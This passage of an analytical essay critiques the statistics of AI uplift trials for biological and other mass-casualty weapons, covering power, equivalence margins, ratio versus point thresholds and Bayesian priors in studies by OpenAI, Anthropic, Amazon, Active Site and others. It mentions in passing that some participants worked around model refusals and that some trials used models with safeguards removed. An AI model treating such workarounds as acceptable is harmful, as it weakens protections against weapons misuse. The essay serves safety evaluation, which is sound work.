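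Averaging the two models also hides a possible difference between them. Teams with one model, LLM A, scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, with a 90% interval from −1.3 to +1.6. A gain of 1.6 points would raise the average plan from about 3.5 to about 5.1. On the graders' scale, 3 means "significant flaws" and 5 means "several modest flaws". An attacker could choose the more helpful model, so the upper end of that model's interval matters more than the average. LLM A also refused many detailed questions, so the trial measured its safeguards as well as its knowledge.

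Teams with LLM A did better than the internet-only teams on operational feasibility in three scenarios and tied in the fourth, but did worse on biological feasibility in three of the four, a split that the combined score doesn't show. Four teams are too few to tell whether either pattern is real.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that unsuitable participants or an unrealistic exercise could have produced their result even if the models were dangerous. The three remaining teams offer some evidence that the scoring could separate good plans from bad. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last of the 15. A team skilled at getting around models' safeguards came first, but its plan didn't go through the group review, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team seems to have succeeded mostly by carefully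 reading scientific papers. The researchers concluded that a team's score probably depended more on its members than on access to a model, which is a good reason to recruit many more teams.

### A gain of 0.88 points

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone did five research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

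GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. An "at most" claim should rest on the upper end of the confidence interval, because the true gain among experts could be larger than the estimate of 0.88.

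OpenAI published no interval, but a footnote allows a rough estimate. According to the footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that and made no correction. This presumably refers to the experts, whose gain was larger. OpenAI used one-sided tests at the 5% level, so the 90% interval must start above zero. Since it is symmetrical around 0.88, it must end below about 1.8. With a margin of 0.9 points, 10% of the scale's range, the result would be inconclusive unless the interval was extremely narrow. If the students' scores varied enough to give an interval as wide as 0 to 1.8, it would run from about −0.6 to +1.1, and OpenAI couldn't rule out material uplift for them either.

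The correction made uplift much harder to detect. With 25 people per group and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest difference that the study had an 80% chance of detecting was

(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.7 standard deviations

A difference of that size would put the average person with the model ahead of about three-quarters of the people without it. OpenAI tested each measure on each task in each group, but did not report how many tests it corrected for.

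| Tests covered by the correction | Smallest difference with 80% power | Power to detect 0.7 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 standard deviations | 80% |
| 10 (accuracy on five tasks, for experts and students) | 1.0 | 46% |
| 50 (all five measures) | 1.1 | 27% |

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test and so underreported the risk. Researchers use the Bonferroni correction, he wrote, to guard against "fishing expeditions", in which they try many comparisons and report whichever one looks interesting. But OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether the model made people more accurate, and one test of total accuracy would have answered it. By OpenAI's own account, the result would have been significant. Marcus added that a null hypothesis can't be proved in any case, and that 25 people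 per group was a very small sample.

He is right that correcting for dozens of tests is a poor choice in a study meant to give early warning, especially when the researchers have a single question. But OpenAI didn't name total accuracy as its main outcome beforehand, and critics who pick it after seeing the footnote are also choosing a test by its result. The data are best described as suggestive evidence that GPT-4 helped experts. OpenAI comes close to this in its discussion section, writing that access "may increase experts' ability" to find information about biological threats.

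Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On one of the five tasks, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus described this as a fourfold increase. The gain is 12 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about −3 to +28, so it is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. He also noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 with the model than without it, and compared this to getting five tails in five coin flips, a one in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the experts who got GPT-4 happened to be slightly better biologists, all five comparisons would tend to favour the model.

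OpenAI was open about most of these problems. It wrote that the sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected" and that missing a danger could do more harm than a false alarm. It had kept the study small partly to avoid teaching more people about biological threats. That is a good reason for a small sample, but also a reason to choose one main outcome in advance, which would have raised the study's power without adding participants.

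Other features of the trial probably reduced the measured uplift. Some participants chose to ignore GPT-4. The students had the ordinary version, and some spent considerable time trying to get around its refusals, while the experts had a research version that answered directly. Nobody could use the model with web browsing or data analysis.

GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, but researchers still cite both results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, reports that OpenAI found "at most a mild, non-significant uplift" and that RAND found no statistically significant difference.

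### Ratios with an undefined margin of error

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a similar trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

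The internet-only group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Unlike RAND and OpenAI, it compared the results with stated thresholds. The risk would remain acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less, and there would be significant additional risk at a ratio of 5 or more.

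Anthropic did not define the "±", and the conclusion depends heavily on what it means. The table gives approximate 90% intervals for the ratios under three interpretations, assuming nine people in each group.

| If "±" is | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation between participants | 1.9 to 3.7 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.7 to 4.2 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The standard error of the average | 1.1 to 28 | 0.7 to 18 |

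The intervals are wide because a ratio is very sensitive to its denominator, and a sample of nine gives an imprecise estimate of how well people do with the internet alone.

For Opus 4, the upper end is above 2.8 in every row. Anthropic handled this inconclusive result correctly. Although 2.53 was below the threshold, it called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out" the need for a stricter set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, and released the model with them.

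Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not need those safeguards. The trial supports this under the first reading, narrowly fails to under the second, and provides almost no information under the third. Participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic also relied on other evidence, including interviews in which specialists questioned the model. Without that evidence, readers would have needed to know what "±" meant before they could accept the decision.

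A different problem with the upper threshold is that it may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times the internet-only score of 25% would be 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, the largest possible ratio was 4, and no model could have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because it would require a score of 105%.

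Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents this trial as an update to RAND's and attributes the different result to better models. That is plausible given how quickly models had improved, but RAND's teams had struggled with refusals, whereas Anthropic's participants used models without safeguards. The two studies also had different participants, tasks and graders. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the change came from the models' knowledge.

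A later Anthropic trial shows that a small study can establish uplift when the effect is large. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the trial, in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol for recreating a virus. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical errors each protocol contained. The 12 people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six with only the internet, although their protocols still averaged 4.3 critical errors. Comparisons between trials with different conditions can easily mislead. People with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, while people with the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial. The newer model may have been no worse, since the groups were small and those with Opus 4.5 had four days rather than three.

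Anthropic no longer needs such trials to justify its safeguards against known weapons. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make these weapons.

### How joint conditions hide uplift

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a much larger study by Amazon. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and collected usable plans from 527 participants, most of whom had a little relevant education. In each domain, one group of about 45 people planned for a day without the model, then revised their plans with it on a second day. A second group planned only without the model, and a third planned with it from the start.

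Gupta and colleagues measured "generative" uplift by comparing new plans written with the model to new plans written without it, and "revisionist" uplift by comparing the first group's plans before and after revision. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Their many measures included the accuracy of each stage and the chance that the whole plan would work.

The researchers counted uplift as material if, on at least one measure, the gains in both comparisons were significant after a Bonferroni correction and amounted to at least 10% of the measure's range. Only the radiological domain met this standard. They reported "no material uplift" in the biological and nuclear domains. In the chemical domain, they found operational gains when people revised their plans, but these gains didn't meet the standard.

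They explained that the joint conditions give confidence that any uplift reflects "a substantive improvement in plan quality rather than statistical noise". They also wanted to fix the criteria in advance so that nobody could rationalise the results afterward. These are good reasons to use strict criteria when claiming that a model does give material uplift.

But every added condition makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be missed. If two independent tests each have 80% power, both will detect a real effect only 64% of the time, and three will do so only 51% of the time. Amazon's two comparisons aren't fully independent because both use the first group's original plans. If those plans are unusually good, both gains will look smaller. This raises the chance of passing both tests only slightly, to perhaps 66%. If passing either of two independent tests had been enough, the chance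 of detection would have been 96%. That rule would fit the danger better, since an attacker who gets useful help in writing a plan doesn't also need help in revising one.

The requirement for an observed gain of 10% also excludes many models that meet the threshold. If a model's true gain is exactly 10%, the observed gain will fall below that by chance about half the time. Because the requirement applies to both comparisons, a study would miss such a model about three times in four, however many participants it had.

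The next table combines the conditions for a single measure scored from 0 to 100. It assumes that 45 people write new plans with the model, 90 write them without it, and 45 revise their plans. It also assumes a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.5 between a person's original and revised scores, and a correction for 30 tests. Gupta and colleagues did not publish these last three figures or a power calculation, so the results only illustrate how the rule works.

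| What the rule requires | Chance of detection, true gain of 10 points | True gain of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| A significant gain in new plans | 78% | 98% |
| The same, after correction | 34% | 83% |
| The same, and an observed gain of at least 10 points | 34% | 83% |
| The same again for revised plans | 20% | 80% |

In this example, the third condition affects revised plans, where the estimates are more precise, but not new plans, where the correction already requires an observed gain of about 11.5 points. A model that helps on many measures has more chances to pass, since it needs to pass on only one. But the rule is still likely to miss it if its true gain is close to the margin.

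On some measures, the gain could not have reached 10 points. Technical specialists gave the biological plans written or revised with the model an average chance of 2.6% of causing mass casualties, so the gain would have been at most 2.6 points even if the other plans had no chance at all. The model could have doubled the chance of success from 1.3% to 2.6% without meeting the 10-point margin. For events this rare and this harmful, a ratio would have been a better margin.

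The study was probably large enough to support some claims of safety, but Gupta and colleagues did not test for them directly. Under the assumptions above, the 90% interval for the gain in new plans extends about 6 points on either side of the observed gain. An observed gain below 4 points would therefore show that the true gain on that measure was less than 10 points, but an observed gain of 7 would not rule out a true gain of 10 or more. Under Amazon's rule, both results would count as "no material uplift".

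The same problem affects the follow-up. Amazon gave the model further safety training, updated its content filters and tested it again, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. These changes may well have worked. But if the original model's true radiological gain was near the margin on a single measure, a second study with the same rule would probably have cleared the model without any changes. Gupta and colleagues describe the original radiological result as only "slightly above" the threshold, so this is a realistic possibility. To show that the changes worked, Amazon would need an interval for the remaining uplift that lay entirely below the margin.

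### Expert-level ratings without expert plans

Gupta and colleagues also asked technical specialists whether the plans produced with the model reached expert level. The specialists rated 69% of the chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological at expert level or higher. All four figures exceeded the study's threshold of 10%, and the researchers concluded that expert-level instruction is "a baseline capability".

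The study included no plans by experts, although its result looks like a parity claim. The specialists had to compare each plan with their own idea of what an expert would write. If experts had written plans under the same time limit, the specialists might have rated only half of them expert-level, which would make 69% remarkable. If they had rated nearly all of them expert-level, 19% would show a large shortfall. The researchers also didn't report the ratings for plans written without the model. If 60% of those chemical plans had also reached expert level, the 69% would mostly reflect generous grading or easily available information.

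Amazon could have fixed this cheaply by asking some specialists to write plans under the same conditions and mixing these with the others before grading. That would also have checked the study's assay sensitivity.

### No uplift without a comparison group

The old error still appears in new reports. In November 2026, Reflection AI published the *Beam Model Technical Report* for a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had given 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another downloadable model. There was no control group with only internet access.

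Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user who scored 56 accounted for most of the difference. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small, that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant had distorted the averages. It nonetheless concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices who want to do harm.

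The study cannot support that conclusion because it had no internet-only group and so did not measure uplift. The many zero scores also do not show that the models are harmless. One of the ten people who used Beam scored above zero, so the 95% upper limit on the share of similar people who would do so with Beam is 39%. If none of them could do so with the internet alone, 39% would be a very large uplift.

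Reflection mainly wanted to know whether Beam adds risk beyond that of models people can already download, and Kimi K3 is a reasonable comparison for this. But the result is inconclusive too, because the 90% interval for the difference in the share of people scoring above zero runs from 37 percentage points higher with Kimi K3 to 18 points higher with Beam. Reflection also considered other tests and regarded the trial as only one piece of evidence.

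Reflection would need about 111 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that Beam raises the share of people who score above zero by less than 10 percentage points over the internet alone. This assumes that one person in ten scores above zero with or without the model.

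## Judging uplift studies based on laboratory and computer tasks

A plan is only dangerous if someone can carry it out, so a few researchers have tested practical skill by asking novices to do harmless laboratory work that requires some of the same skills as making a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, a trial run by the research nonprofit Active Site.

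### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safeguards turned off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions, with a goal for each task but no instructions. The main outcome was completing all three "core" tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

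The design was unusually careful. The researchers registered the trial before it started and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before the random assignment. Four people in the internet-only group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

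| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) |
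| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) |

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues reported no significant difference (p = 0.76).

### Why the trial had so little power

The researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. About 75 people per group give 90% power to detect a gap that wide. They expected 53% to succeed at cell culture with the internet alone, close to the actual 55%. But they expected 58.5% to succeed at assembling DNA, and only 18% did. They expected 42% to succeed at producing a virus, and only 12% did. Because the main outcome required success on all three tasks, these two overestimates were enough to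 invalidate the power calculation.

Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Doubling the odds of success (successes divided by failures) would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and the trial would have missed an effect of that size about two times in three. Its true power was probably even lower, because so few people succeeded that the researchers replaced their preregistered test with a stricter exact test, which would detect that effect only about a quarter of the time.

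If models made no difference, a trial would need roughly 370 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubled success rate, nearly five times as many as Active Site's trial had. Luca Righetti, a senior author of that trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

### Ten points or a doubling

Nobody set a margin for "no material uplift" in advance, and the conclusion depends on whether the margin is a difference or a ratio.

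| Margin | Success rate it would allow, up from 6.6% | Upper end of the 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16.6% | 6.9 points | No material uplift |
| 5 points | 11.6% | 6.9 points | Inconclusive |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 2.62 times | Inconclusive |
| 5 times | 33% | 2.62 times | No material uplift |

With 90% intervals, the upper ends fall to about 5.4 points and 2.2 times, and all four results stay the same. A developer could therefore say that the trial ruled out an uplift of 10 points, a critic could reply that it didn't rule out a doubling, and both would be right. They disagree only about the margin, since a 10-point gain would multiply the success rate by two and a half.

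A margin in points is also too easy to meet when success is rare. If nobody in either group had completed the core tasks, the 95% interval would run from about −5 to +5 points, and the trial would have passed the 10-point test. A trial with impossible tasks would therefore pass whatever the models could do. In the five individual tasks, where success was more common, only the result for assembling DNA rules out a 10-point gain. A ratio is the better choice for measuring completion of the core tasks.

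The same choice affects how surprising the result was. In a companion survey, biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial's interval excludes the predicted gain of 15 percentage points, but not the predicted ratio of 2.25. The forecasts clearly underestimated how hard the tasks would be, with or without models.

The survey can also be used to connect a margin to harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 trial ruled out a fivefold uplift. But a developer that chose a fivefold uplift as its margin would be treating any increase in outbreak risk short of a doubling as too small to matter.

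### Signs that the models helped

The best evidence of uplift comes from cell culture, where the gain of 13.6 points narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The test that the researchers first registered would have given a p-value of about 0.04. They changed it for a good reason and before they knew who was in which group, so nobody picked the test for its result. Still, whether the gain was "significant" depended on a choice between two reasonable formulas. The interval, from −2 to +28 points, is much more informative because it shows that the data are consistent with a very large uplift.

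That comparison includes everyone the researchers randomly assigned. It counts the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, unless they had already succeeded. Hong and colleagues also ran a "per-protocol" analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 64 in each group. In that analysis, 51 people succeeded with models (80%) and 40 without (63%), a difference of 17 points with an interval from 1 to 32 and p = 0.025.

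Including dropouts lowers both groups' success rates and can hide a real gain, but excluding them may make the groups less comparable, because people who persist with a model may differ from people who persist without one. A developer claiming no material uplift should have to show it in both analyses. For cell culture, neither analysis comes close to showing this with a 10-point margin. The researchers tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one significant result might be luck. This weakens the evidence that models help with cell culture, but it doesn't support a claim of no uplift.

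After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a model to all five tasks together, so that data from the easier tasks could improve the estimates for the harder ones. The estimated ratio was 1.32 for the core tasks (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a hypothetical new task of the same kind (0.74 to 2.62). The paper's abstract reports the second estimate, whose upper limit matches the main outcome's by coincidence. The pooled estimate makes a modest benefit look more likely than the main result does, but it too is compatible with no benefit and with a doubling. It also depends on the assumption that models help to a similar degree on different tasks.

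Partial progress also suggests that models helped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the group with models. This is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin flips, because the same people attempted every task and nobody could complete a later step without the earlier ones. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. Partial progress matters for safety because a real attacker could keep working after eight weeks.

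### From "not significant" to "no uplift"

The paper's abstract reports signs of a modest benefit but concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" the share of novices who completed complex laboratory work. That conclusion is reasonable if "substantially" means tripling the success rate, but not if it means doubling it. The discussion section makes the stronger claim that access to models "did not improve" the main outcome, although the same sentence includes the caveat that there were too few successes to learn much.

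Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, is better. It calls the intervals wide and says that the data give "some confidence there was not a large effect". It also gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 times for the uplift, which comes from the pooled analysis. People who quote that range should say so, because the interval for the main outcome alone is 0.24 to 2.62.

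Righetti writes in the METR post that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, which is sensible because the trial made very large uplift less plausible. Others have treated the result as proof of no effect. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans titled their November 2026 SecureBio and RAND reanalysis *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, although the trial never established that there was no uplift. They report that some people attributed the result to the hands-on knowledge that laboratory work requires, and others to the weakness of mid-2025 models. Both explanations assume that there was no uplift.

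### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience took part. Five were randomly assigned to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five to use the internet alone. Each person had two attempts at a three-day procedure to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

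| Outcome | With o1 | Internet only | Difference in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +40 (−9 to +70) |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +20 (−25 to +56) |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | +20 (−26 to +56) |

The researchers write that the results are "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but the results are equally consistent with no uplift. With five people per group, a one-sided exact test gives a significant result only if at least four more people succeed in one group than in the other. Each person changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points, so small errors also matter. The paper's text mentions one second-attempt success in the internet-only group, but its list of individual results shows two.

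The design also made uplift harder to detect. When participants got stuck, an expert gave them brief guidance, which may have helped the internet-only group more because they had no model to ask. The researchers concluded that the procedure was too easy for people without AI, which leaves little room for a model to help. Active Site's core tasks, by contrast, were too hard. For a fixed number of participants, a doubling of the success rate is easiest to detect on a task that a sizeable minority, perhaps 20 to 40%, can do without a model.

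The study was useful as a pilot because it revealed practical problems. For example, an earlier version of the AI system, which used video and voice, often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should describe such problems instead of aiming for statistical power. The next section considers this proposal.

### Novices at a computer

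Models helped novices much more on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. In the study of eight sets of tasks discussed earlier, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

The figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates how many times more often people were right with models. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. If accuracy without models was exactly 5%, the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with them. That is 2.4 to 5.3 times as high, or a gain of 7 to 22 percentage points.

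The computer study establishes that models at least doubled accuracy, but not that they raised it by more than 10 points. A developer that used only a 10-point margin would find no material uplift in the laboratory trial and an inconclusive result in the computer study. With only a twofold margin, it would find an inconclusive result in the laboratory trial and material uplift in the computer study.

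The evidence that models help on these tasks is strong, though the study's design was less rigorous than Active Site's. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using models and not using them. Another 47 people, who could program, typically did one coding exercise each. Because the first group did most of the questions, the result depends heavily on how well those ten people used the models.

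### Did the novices beat experts?

Zhang and colleagues also write that novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four sets of questions that had an expert baseline. The table includes two of those three sets and the fourth, on which experts did better. The intervals are calculated on the assumptions that one novice with models answered each question and that the experts' scores are exact.

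| Test | Questions | Novices with models | Experts | Novices' lead in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 27.7% | 22.2% | +5.5 (−4 to +15) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 41.3% | 31.0% | +10.3 (−3 to +23) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 25.3% | 32.5% | −7.2 (−19 to +4) |

None of the three differences is clear. On the virology test, the interval would barely meet a 5-point margin for matching experts, but "outperformed" is too strong.

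The true intervals are wider, because the experts' scores are uncertain too. How much wider depends partly on the number of experts, which the paper's description of the expert baseline doesn't include. If ten experts had set the baseline and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example, their average alone would be uncertain by about 9 points either way. Without the number of experts and the spread of their scores, nobody can work out whether a 5-point lead is statistically significant.

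The novices were also allowed at least three times as long as the experts, who might have done considerably better with more time. The results do suggest that people with no training in biology can use models to score in the range of specialists who work quickly and without AI, which is worrying whether or not the novices are better.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, about twice the score of novices using models and well above that of the experts. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the best model scored 61%, compared with 42% for novices using models. A study of novices using models therefore measures their skill with AI as well as the model's knowledge.

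### Why the two studies differ

One study found a significant effect and the other did not, but this alone does not show that the effects differ. It is better to compare the effects directly. The ratio of success rates was about 3.6 at the computer and 0.79 in the laboratory. Given the uncertainty in both, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the true ratios were equal. This is moderate evidence of a real difference, although accuracy on a set of questions is a different kind of outcome from completing three laboratory tasks.

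The most obvious explanation is that a model can answer a written question for someone but can't handle the equipment. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching. People without AI also had much longer to catch up in the laboratory trial, where they had eight weeks and could repeat each task as often as they liked. Novices at the computer had between 90 minutes and 13 hours per task. Some of the computer questions, including those in the Virology Capabilities Test, were also selected to exclude any that non-experts could answer by searching online, which kept scores low without a model.

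Novices in the laboratory may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although photographs might have led to better troubleshooting advice. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at cell culture, though with only 77 people that result is inconclusive too.

Bad advice was another cause of failure. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task, which starts with choosing materials, a step people can do at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many had also ordered wrong materials, and by their last attempt 27 of the 60 were using a wrong combination. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 with a workable approach, of whom 12 succeeded.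 Their success rate was therefore 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted as having a workable approach, so poor hands-on skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to.

The reanalysis traced these choices only for people with models, so it can help explain why they failed but can't show how much better or worse they did than people without models. Its most important finding for current decisions is that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find greater uplift, but better answers to the old questions don't show that people would do better in the laboratory. Until someone repeats the trial with newer models, the 2025 interval applies only to the models that people used then.

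Repeating the trial at the same size would have limited use. Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that would matter for policy. If 6.6% of people again succeeded without a model, a trial with 76 people per group would have about an 80% chance of detecting that uplift, which would more than triple the success rate. It would still have little chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. Before recruiting more people, Active Site could allow more time or choose somewhat easier core tasks, so that more participants succeed in both groups.

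## Bayesian, decision-based and descriptive alternatives

A trial large enough to pass a margin test can be slow and expensive, and a smaller one is often inconclusive. Some researchers would rather calculate the probability of a material uplift, weigh the consequences of acting on what they know, or closely observe how people use the model.

### The probability that uplift is small

A developer that runs an uplift study usually wants to know how likely its model is to give material uplift. Researchers can estimate this probability with Bayesian methods, but not with a p-value. They start with a prior, a probability distribution describing what they believed about the uplift before the study. They combine it with the data to get a posterior, which describes what they should believe afterwards, and use the posterior to calculate the probability that the uplift is below the margin.

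Drug regulators are taking up this approach. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft, describes trials that succeed if

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts and c is the required probability. In a noninferiority trial, researchers base a on the margin. Bayesian methods therefore need a margin as much as TOST does, since the data can't determine how small a difference has to be before it stops mattering.

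Bayesian methods also let researchers add earlier evidence to a small study. The FDA's examples include Rebyota, a treatment for a recurring gut infection, whose main trial formally incorporated data from an earlier one. Hong and colleagues similarly pooled results from five laboratory tasks into one estimate. Using earlier trials is riskier with AI because earlier AI trials tested weaker models.

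The price of these advantages is that the answer depends on the prior. Take the invented trial from the first section, in which five of 25 people succeeded with the internet alone and nine of 25 with a model. The observed uplift is 16 points, with a standard error of 12.5. If the prior is a normal distribution, the average of the posterior is approximately

w × prior average + (1 − w) × observed uplift

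where w = (1 / prior SD²) / (1 / prior SD² + 1 / standard error²), and SD is the standard deviation. The table shows the probability that the uplift is below a 10-point margin under three priors. The open prior treats every difference from −100 to +100 points as equally likely. The sceptical prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the worried prior is centred on 15 with a standard deviation of 10.

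| Prior | Before the trial | After 25 people per group | After 500 per group, same success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 55% | 32% | 2% |
| Sceptical | 98% | 95% | 18% |
| Worried | 31% | 25% | 1% |

With 25 people per group, the sceptical prior gets 86% of the weight, so the estimated uplift shrinks from 16 points to about 2. A developer with that prior could announce a 95% probability of no material uplift, even though its trial had raised the probability of material uplift.

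The FDA suggests sceptical priors for drugs when similar ones have repeatedly failed, because such priors make a benefit harder to claim. In an uplift study, the same kind of prior makes safety easier to claim. A developer that claims safety should have to show that the claim also holds under a worried prior. This is achievable. If the larger trial had found a 20% success rate in both groups, the worried prior would still have led to a probability above 99.9% that the uplift was below 10 points. The FDA also wants companies to specify and justify the prior in advance, which matters most in small trials.

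### The region of practical equivalence and the Bayes factor

Researchers who want a verdict from a posterior often use a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), the range of differences they treat as practically zero. It serves the same purpose as the margin. Kruschke's *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (2018) explains the usual rule. Researchers find the 95% highest-density interval, which consists of the values with the highest probability density that together make up 95% of the posterior. They accept equivalence if the whole interval lies inside the region, reject it if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise withhold judgement. In the small trial, the open prior gives an interval from about −8 to +40 points, so a region of −10 to +10 leaves the question undecided.

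This rule can give different verdicts on the same data and prior, depending on the scale used. *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it* (Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the flaw with a fictional hamster trained to recognise unsafe cheese. The hamster gets 32 of 47 pieces right, and its owners regard a success rate of 47% to 53% as guessing. Measured as a probability, the interval runs from 54% to 80%, so they conclude that the hamster isn't guessing. Measured as odds, the interval runs from 1.02 to 3.61 and overlaps the guessing range, which ends at 1.13, so they have to withhold judgement. The paper recommends an interval that cuts off equal probability at each end, because it gives the same answer on both scales. Uplift researchers should use this kind of interval, since some report differences and others odds ratios.

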